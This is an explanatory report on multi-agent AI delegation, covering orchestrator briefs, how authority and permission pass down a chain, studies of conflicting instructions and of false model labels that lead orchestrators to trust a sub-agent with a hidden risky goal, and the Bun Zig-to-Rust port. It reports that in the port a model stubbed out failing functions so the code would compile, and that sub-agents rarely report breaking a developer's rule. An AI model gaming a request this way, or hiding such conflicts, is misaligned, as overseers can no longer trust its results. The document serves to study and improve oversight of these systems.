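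Asking for better notes did little in Liu's games. Neither a request to revise the old note nor a ledger of confirmed and open points helped nearly as much as letting the writer read the record. Longer notes did help. When the limit went up to 1,500 characters, the score on the ten worst games rose from 1.65 to 3.83. Keeping the full record takes storage space, but it doesn't have to fill the context window of the agent doing the work. For a requirement like the shop owner's, the record needs only one sentence in her own words, which an orchestrator could copy unchanged into the brief at every level.

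## Whose authority a delegated instruction carries

Copying the shop owner's words into a brief preserves what she said, but the sub-agent also needs to know that she said it. Suppose its brief reads, "The accountant has confirmed the tax rate. Publish the pages." The owner may have told the orchestrator this, or the company that runs the system may have a standing rule about when to publish. Or the orchestrator may have misread an old email, in which case nobody has approved anything. The sub-agent can't see the conversation, so it can't tell from the brief which of these happened.

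A model that receives a delegated instruction has to decide whether the instruction carries the authority of the user, the company that deployed the system, or nobody. Hostile text that an orchestrator reads can also end up in the briefs it writes.

### What the developers' rules cover

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an instruction's authority depends on the role of whoever gives it. A "principal" is anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and there are three kinds: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator is a company or individual that builds something with Claude, and usually gives instructions in the system prompt. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

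A model can be another model's operator or user, because these roles depend on position in the conversation. When Claude briefs other copies of Claude, the orchestrator acts as their operator, their user or both. Anything they return counts as information rather than an instruction. If a sub-agent reports that the prices are correct and adds "publish now", the orchestrator should weigh the claim about the prices but has no duty to publish.

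A sub-agent can use these rules to judge how far to trust a brief, but not to find out whether the orchestrator is passing on something the person decided. Anthropic also wants Claude to follow an operator's unexplained instructions, such as an airline's rule against discussing the weather, if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could do more harm. Shops commonly want to publish price lists, so a sub-agent that follows these rules would probably publish one if instructed to. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be unclear in systems with several models and expects to give more detailed guidance.

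It would help to apply another rule, that Claude should be more careful with instructions that loosen its limits than with those that tighten them. If unverified text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should give it only a user's level of trust, but can readily follow it if it asks for more caution. Similarly, a sub-agent reading a brief could accept "don't publish yet" from almost anyone, but would need a source for "the accountant has confirmed the rate."

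OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) resolves conflicts between instructions through a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with its own level of authority. Text returned by a tool has no authority by default, so when a sub-agent's report arrives as a tool result, the orchestrator can use the information in it but isn't bound by any instructions it contains. A brief's authority seems to depend on whether the program delivers it as a developer message or a user message.

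Quoted text also has no authority by default under the *Model Spec*, so a sub-agent could read the shop owner's "publish nothing until my accountant has confirmed the tax rate" as background. An orchestrator that follows the advice to quote her in the brief should also say that the quotation is a requirement.

### Passing on permission

An orchestrator should not be able to grant more permission than it holds. Suppose a shop owner lets it prepare pages but not publish them. If it can instruct a sub-agent that has publishing access, it can get around her restriction by asking the sub-agent to publish the pages. Security engineers would call the sub-agent a "confused deputy", which is a program that misuses its own access on behalf of someone with less access.

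The rule for a chain of agents is short:

permissions of the sub-agent ⊆ permissions of the orchestrator ⊆ permissions of the person,

where ⊆ means that the left side includes nothing that is missing from the right. However many levels the chain has, permission can stay the same or shrink on the way down, but it can't grow. Anthropic sets a similar limit for people, since an operator can't give users more trust than the operator has. Its passage on orchestrators doesn't repeat the limit.

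A sub-agent can meet this rule and still act outside its task. In OpenAI's beta feature for developers, sub-agents share the tools available to the whole request, so one asked only to compare prices can also publish them if the orchestrator has a publishing tool. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the main safeguard is the wording of the sub-agent's brief.

Access to a tool is also different from permission to use it now. The shop owner wants the pages published, but only after her accountant replies. Removing the publishing tool would prevent the pages from being published too early, but it would also prevent them from being published after the reply. To enforce the whole instruction, a program would have to record when the accountant replies and keep the tool locked until then.

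A brief can also enlarge a task without anyone deciding to. Suppose the owner asks for new prices on her product pages, and the orchestrator writes, "Bring the product pages up to date." The sub-agent gets editing access to the pages because the prices are on them. It then rewrites old descriptions and deletes discontinued products, since both are out of date. If it briefs another agent to bring the pages "up to date," that agent has no way to tell that the request was about prices.

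Each step is reasonable given the one before, and a reviewer who saw only the brief would approve the result. Constraint drift that turns permission to inspect a system into permission to change it is a more dangerous version of the same problem.

### Which of two conflicting instructions wins

A developer may write "never publish without approval" in a sub-agent's system prompt, and an orchestrator may then send that sub-agent a brief with instructions to publish. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied this general kind of conflict in *Position, Role or Label?*. An instruction's source usually determines its position in the text, the role of the message that carries it (such as system or user), and any label naming the author. The researchers kept the wording the same and varied how it reached the model.

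The 1,080 scenarios covered five kinds of task, including choosing a tool and deciding where to save a file. In one, the model received a different capitalization style for the same field names from each of five sources: an operator's policy, a project's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. The small model Qwen3 8B followed the tool result, which has the least authority in the usual ranking.

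The researchers tested 14 open models, 12 of them both with and without extended reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies across the resulting 26 set-ups. The table gives the range across set-ups. The percentages exclude replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

| Model family | First instruction wins, both in one message | First instruction wins, separate messages | Operator's policy, sent first, beats a later instruction |
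|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models usually followed the first, but for the Qwen models this preference often reversed when the lines came in separate messages. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above developers' and developers' above users', protected the operator's policy better but sometimes took no action. Counting those replies, the larger model followed the policy in 51% of these conflicts and the smaller one in 35%.

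In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The gap appeared in all 26 set-ups and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, so the policy's position relative to them may explain the difference. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the system message never had this disadvantage, and with gpt-oss it helped.

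Explicit ranks helped the Qwen models when they used extended reasoning. When every instruction carried a priority number, the largest model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 95% of the replies that followed either one, compared with 76% without extended reasoning. But across all usable replies, no set-up reached 95%, even with only two ranks.

At most 2.9% of replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to the researchers' keyword search. If sub-agents behave similarly, one that breaks the developer's rule to follow its brief will rarely tell the orchestrator.

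The study can't show how often that happens, because none of its five sources was an orchestrator writing a brief. Most of the instructions were single lines, and the models tested did not include Claude or the GPT models that OpenAI sells. Still, a sub-agent's brief normally arrives in a separate message after its system prompt, and Qwen models abandoned the operator's policy most often in that arrangement. A developer who relies on the system prompt to keep a sub-agent from publishing should test whether it does.

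### How a name can bring authority

Orchestrators also have to decide which sub-agents to trust, often from only a short description of each. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether the model name in that description affects the decision. They gave an orchestrator four sub-agents, one of which secretly had a risky goal, such as ignoring danger or carrying out an attack. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a sub-agent it had chosen.

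The descriptions could show a sub-agent's model, its tier (strong or cheap), or whether it came from the orchestrator's model family. These labels were true in some tasks, and the researchers hid or swapped them in others. They ran 1,890 tasks with eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three agent programs, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner that would delete every cache folder. The orchestrator let a sub-agent run it because that sub-agent was falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own family. The sub-agent that really belonged to that family only inspected the script. Another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion, and the run still ended as a success.

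With eight orchestrators in the program OpenCode, false family labels increased how often the risky sub-agent received work, from 62.3% to 77.7% of tasks. Its answer determined what happened in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Swapping model names similarly increased how often it received work, from 64.2% to 79.1%, but swapping tiers barely changed this overall.

Orchestrators obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with false ones. This increase is much larger than the increase in work assigned, but it is harder to interpret. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the group of models behind the labels changed along with the labels. If the same is true of some of these averages, part of the increase may come from the sub-agents themselves rather than the labels.

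Orchestrators often treated a sub-agent's risky answer as authoritative even after another sub-agent contradicted it. They acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of such cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of orchestrator and program, though GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half. Cases with a contradiction make up a small part of the study, which counts 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after one. More often, no contradiction reached the orchestrator. A model judged the runs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with experts' verdicts on a sample of 96.

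Orchestrators still preferred the risky answer 24.0% of the time when the correction came from the same model family as that answer, compared with 3.3% when it came from a different family. This gives developers a reason to use another company's model as a critic, but only if the orchestrator waits for the criticism before acting.

Mao and colleagues also tested two ways of handling the labels, with Minimax M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three programs, although the harm left at the end of a run rose slightly in two programs. Verifying that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three. A genuine label shows which model a sub-agent runs on, but the risky sub-agent could be running on a trusted model with bad instructions.

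### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a broader set of rules in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026). They define delegation as dividing up work and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. They say it needs clear boundaries, a clear statement of intent and some basis for trust between the parties. Their proposal covers both people and models, whether they are delegating or being delegated to.

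One proposal is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires and let it pass on only some of them. A suggested mechanism is a digital token that lists what its holder may do. The holder can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any, so the token would prevent an agent from granting more permissions than it has.

Accountability runs back up the chain. If the orchestrator delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to a second, the first must check the second's work and vouch for it to the orchestrator. In a long chain, responsibility may be spread so thinly that nobody really holds it, or a person may be blamed for actions they had no real chance to control. The researchers therefore suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask a person to renew its authority.

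Under their approach to verification, the orchestrator should delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If a task is too vague or too much work to check, the orchestrator should keep splitting it until the parts can be checked. "Publish after the accountant confirms the rate" passes this test because someone can check whether the accountant sent a confirmation. "Make the pages more appealing" is hard to split into parts with clear answers.

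The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, but other studies have tested similar pieces. Sun and colleagues' authorisation check prevented nearly all forbidden actions in their office tasks, which supports checking authority before acting. Mao and colleagues' result with genuine labels is a reason for caution about signed credentials, one of the proposal's ways of building trust, if they establish only who an agent is. None of the experiments described here tests the narrowing tokens, the chain of people and agents vouching for each other, or the points where an agent must stop and renew its authority.

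### What checking costs

All this checking might make delegation too slow to be worthwhile. Mao and colleagues measured the overhead of one such check, which required the orchestrator to verify a sub-agent's advice before anything changed the files. The results below are for Minimax M3, and higher scores are worse in the last two columns.

| Program | Seconds per task, without and with the check | Shortfall in the user's task | Harm left at the end |
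|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 153, 341 | 14.8, 9.8 | 17.6, 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 285, 370 | 51.1, 43.9 | 16.7, 17.7 |
| Pi | 132, 187 | 17.7, 12.3 | 20.6, 21.6 |

The check made tasks take 1.3 to 2.2 times as long, but it improved the work in all three programs. It was mainly meant to reduce the remaining harm, but it had almost no effect on that harm. In OpenClaw, a safer answer reached the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks, which left it little to check against.

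Some of the delay may have had other causes. In OpenCode, hiding the labels alone raised the time to 270 seconds, although hiding a name requires no checking. The comparison also covers only one orchestrator and excludes the time a person might spend answering approval requests. Anthropic considers it a fault in Claude to check in more often than necessary on simple tasks, because this makes the model annoying and less useful.

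The timing results better support a few well-placed checks. When all four sub-agents had replied and the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A check is therefore most useful just before an action that is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues likewise accept that their full procedure isn't worth the overhead for short, low-stakes tasks.

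The shop owner's sub-agent could write and correct draft pages without asking anyone. It would need to stop once, before publishing, to check for the accountant's reply.

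## What people do once models write the prompts

The orchestrator writes the briefs for the shop owner's new price pages. She still has to say what she wants, including the members' prices and the accountant's approval, and then decide whether the finished pages are right. According to a common argument, once models write the prompts, human effort moves to stating the objective and its limits and deciding what evidence would show that the agents met them. The Brazilian magazine Exame described the user's role in much the same way.

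### The argument for the shift

Writing instructions takes more effort as the number of handoffs grows, and a model can draft a brief in seconds. But the models in PerspectiveGap often gave agents the wrong information, so a person who stops writing briefs may still have to read them.

Only the person can supply the objective, but people rarely supply all of it without help. In Srivastava and colleagues' business tasks, even the human builders failed to learn some facts that the simulated user could have given them. Stating an objective usually takes a conversation, and the result depends partly on which questions the model asks.

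Finally, the argument depends on people being able to recognise a good result with less effort than it takes to specify one. Sometimes they clearly can. The shop owner forgot to mention her trade customers, but she might notice the mistake as soon as she saw a trade customer's page with the wrong price. If she would need three hours to change 200 prices by hand and 20 minutes to compare the finished pages with her list, delegating would save her time even if she had to send a few pages back.

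The charity director is in a harder position. If her analyst reports that the spring mailing loses £4,000 a year, she might need someone to repeat most of the analysis to find out whether the figure is right. The repaired brief made checking easier by asking the analyst to show how it calculated each figure. A good result is easy to recognise when there is something independent to compare it with, such as a price list. Otherwise, someone has to create that comparison as part of specifying the work.

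### Porting Bun to Rust

A software project from May 2026 shows how much one person can delegate when a good means of comparison already exists. Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun kept suffering from memory leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, has a compiler that rejects many of the mistakes behind them. (A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run.)

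Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

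Before any agent started, he decided to translate everything at once and to keep the Rust code so close to the Zig code that his team could still maintain it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the guide was 600 lines long. One rule banned several standard Rust components, because Bun has its own way of handling files and networks. Another required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to satisfy Rust's memory rules, so that people comparing the two versions wouldn't be confused.

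A second document dealt with memory. Agents went through the data structures in the old code, worked out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to use. Reviewing agents checked both documents, and Sumner read them himself.

He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, many built around this loop, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. In one case, the compiler accepted code that would have freed the same piece of memory twice, and a reviewer that had seen only the changed code found the error.

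Sumner's main evidence was a set of tests that his team had written for the old version. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run against either version of Bun. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first run on the team's test servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner made the Rust code the main version only after the tests passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried commands on his own machine, and read a lot of the old and new code side by side.

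Sumner couldn't rely on the tests and the compiler for every decision. When he asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile and so met the request as written. Sumner noticed this, along with suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

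For some failures, it was also unclear whether the program or the test was wrong. One test gave Bun a text with 25,000 levels of nesting and would pass only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the text and failed the test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaints that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, which doesn't rule out edits. Editing the nesting test might be the right response, but editing another test might hide a fault. Only someone who knows what the program should do can tell which is the case.

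### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions, faults the old version didn't have, and the team has since fixed them all. One came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, which looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside the assertion always runs, but in the Rust version it runs only in builds used for debugging. That code also did necessary work, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in debugging builds but sometimes broke in the version users get.

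Another regression came from an agent that set a limit to 64 as a temporary value and said so in a comment. The change cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. Presumably none of the test projects did, but a person who read the comment would have known that the 64 was temporary.

Sumner saw the merge as a commitment to the rewrite, but felt he needed more evidence before releasing it. The team put the new code through 11 rounds of automated security review. They also began continuously feeding generated input to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, a claim Willison (2026) found convincing after inspecting his own copy. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable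 release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That release also contained many new features, so checking the port accounts for only part of that time.

Few projects start, as this one did, with an old program that specifies what the new one should do and a set of tests already written. Gergely says repeating the feat requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Someone building a new product has no old version to compare it with. If the builder also writes the tests, the tests can make the product seem further along than it is, as happened in Srivastava and colleagues' study.

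### Steering while the agents work

Sumner was busy in the middle of the task as well as at the beginning and end, where the argument for the shift puts people. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that undid each other's changes. Sumner noticed the problem and asked Claude to add a rule against those commands.

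OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same pattern in how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day at public prices. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

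OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. It concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Some interventions may have been optional, since a researcher can step in to add a preference or speed things up, so the figure doesn't show that half of the tasks would otherwise have failed. A model classified the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Even so, someone who gives an agent work that would take a person half a day can expect to hear from it or check on it before it finishes.

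### More work than people can review

If one person can start 64 agents, somebody has to judge all their work. Programmers normally submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes join the main code. In his critical blog post *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts more than 5,000 open pull requests on the Bun project and quotes Sumner as saying that most of them now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

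*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a company of several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared developers who had started using it with colleagues in the same months. They put the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.

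The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

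The fall from 89% to 68% understates the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the figures for volume and review start from roughly the same date, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People also did more reviewing, but much of the increase was approvals without comment.

The effect on quality is unclear. He and colleagues found that developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and that bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Reviewers don't seem to have been careless with individual AI-written changes, which received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size by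 the same author.

The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it looks at AI coding in general, including work that no orchestrator delegated. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a human review, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower when there was a trace. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users probably produced much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before AI use showed up in the data, so these contributors already got less review than others.

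Contributors who know a project least may have their work checked least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Their changes may have been smaller or simpler, but if the contributor hasn't read the agent's code, skipping the review can mean that no one has.

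### Keeping the ability to judge

Reviewing also depends on skill, which may fade if people stop doing the work themselves. He and colleagues cite research finding that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI-written code was concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widened the gap. They also cite Lüders, Krużycki and Brandt (2026) for the claim that long reliance on AI can erode such skills. That paper proposes a conceptual framework, so it is more useful for explaining the risk than for estimating its size. The company study measured developers' output but did not measure how well they understood it.

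The Bun port shows why the loss would matter. Sumner chose to translate everything at once because he had ported another program from Go to Zig by hand, line by line, in 2021. He recognised the empty functions and suspicious comments as bad signs because he knew what the code should look like. A programmer who joined the project in autumn 2026 would have fewer chances to gain such experience.

Reviewing can also be practice. Someone who compares the old and new code and finds the line that breaks will learn from it. A reviewer who approves a change without comment probably learns much less, so if people have too little time for review, there could gradually be too few who are good at it. A team could measure its reviewers' skill by planting a few known faults in agents' work and counting how many they find, as Smyth and colleagues did with models.

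### Finding the handoff that failed

When a result is wrong, somebody has to find out where the mistake began before they can prevent it next time. Catalogues of failures help by showing where to look. Cemri and colleagues published one called MAST in 2025, based on more than 1,600 records of runs in seven frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise it, MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups:

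- problems in the system's design, such as ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing limits;
- misalignment between agents, such as lost messages and conflicting goals;
- weak verification, where agents check the output badly or not at all.

In the shop owner's case, a brief that leaves out the members' rule belongs in the first group. If one agent adds tax to the prices and another treats them as already including it, the failure belongs in the second. An orchestrator that reports the prices as correct without opening a page belongs in the third.

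Specification and coordination problems accounted for 79% of the failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov contrast these with failures caused by the limits of the model itself, but the two kinds are not fully separate, because a better model may also write better briefs. In Srivastava and colleagues' builds, Opus 5 never left out the field name that weaker orchestrators often dropped.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalogue that focuses more closely on what agents do with each other's messages. Groups of models debated questions in medicine, finance, programming and other fields. Each agent answered, saw the others' answers and could then change its own. The researchers sorted the errors in 3,211 failed debates into six categories, then compared failed debates with 500 that had reached the right answer. The table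 gives the share of debates with each kind of error, including two more specific types.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Specific type: agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Specific type: keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

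Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. Finding a mistake in the record of a failed run therefore doesn't prove that it caused the failure. It is more useful to look for points where an agent had the information to correct the mistake and didn't.

Better evidence also helped more than bigger teams. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Even in the groups with a hierarchy, the agents debated the same question instead of dividing up a task, so the percentages may not carry over to an orchestrator with sub-agents. Still, the *Calamity Club* question failed in a similar way. The right novel was in the sub-agent's search results, but neither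 agent used it.

Researchers have also tried having models read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. Pitre and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that both can be hard to identify even after the failure is known. The Lord Huron song example shows one reason, since a quick reader would blame the sub-agent that answered "2015" although the mistake was already in its brief.

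A person can usually get further by following one requirement through the handoffs. Suppose the shop's website shows members the new prices. If the members' rule is in the owner's request but not in the brief, the orchestrator lost it. If the rule is in the brief but not on the pages, the sub-agent ignored or misunderstood it. If the sub-agent warned that it couldn't find the list of members, but the orchestrator told the owner that everything was finished, the orchestrator left out the warning. For trade customers, the search would end at the owner's request, because nobody had asked about them.

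This finds where the requirement disappeared, but something else might also have contributed to the bad result. To check, a developer can restore the missing rule in that one brief, change nothing else, and rerun the task from there. Ren and colleagues did something similar when they added missing handoffs to their plans. Model outputs vary between runs, so one successful rerun could be luck, and running both versions several times gives a fairer comparison.

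All of this depends on having the records. Anyone who keeps only the final report can't tell whether a flaw in it came from the brief or the search. If the messages between agents are encrypted, as in OpenAI's sample records, a developer may have to work backwards from the results.

### A routine for reviewing delegated work

The failures in these studies suggest a routine that a person can follow without special software. For the shop owner it might go like this:

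1. Before the agents start, write down each requirement and how to check it. Her list would include the new prices for ordinary customers, the old prices for members, and the accountant's approval before anything goes online. This is also the time to ask whether any other kind of customer exists.
2. Put the list beside each brief. Look for requirements that are missing or have changed, and then for details that the request never contained. An agent that edits only the product photographs doesn't need the members' rule, but the agent that edits the prices does.
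3. Check the limits separately. The brief should tell the agent not to publish, name the missing approval, say who can give it and explain what to do in the meantime. The agent's tools should not let it do more than the owner has allowed.
4. Test the result before reading what the agents say about it. She could open the draft pages as an ordinary customer, as a member and as a trade customer, and compare the prices with her own lists.
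5. Read the agents' report last and compare it with the test. If they disagree, follow the requirement back through the handoffs. A damaged brief needs correcting even if the pages turned out right, because a good result can hide one.

She doesn't have to open every page in step 4. If a share *p* of the pages is wrong and she checks *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one mistake is

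1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the pages are wrong, 20 random checks give her a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and 60 checks give her about 95%. But if she views the pages only as an ordinary customer, she won't find the mistake in the members' prices however many she checks, while a single visit as a member would reveal it. Checking one example of each case the request treats differently is therefore a better start than checking a large random sample.

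None of the studies described here tests the whole routine, and it would be excessive for small jobs. Someone who asks an agent to find a file can skip to step 4 and open the file. With 64 agents working over 11 days, nobody could compare every brief with the original request. Sumner focused on the two documents that all the agents shared, tried them on three files, and then read samples of the output while the work went on. A mistake in a shared document reaches every agent, so an hour spent reading one is more useful than an hour spent on any single brief.
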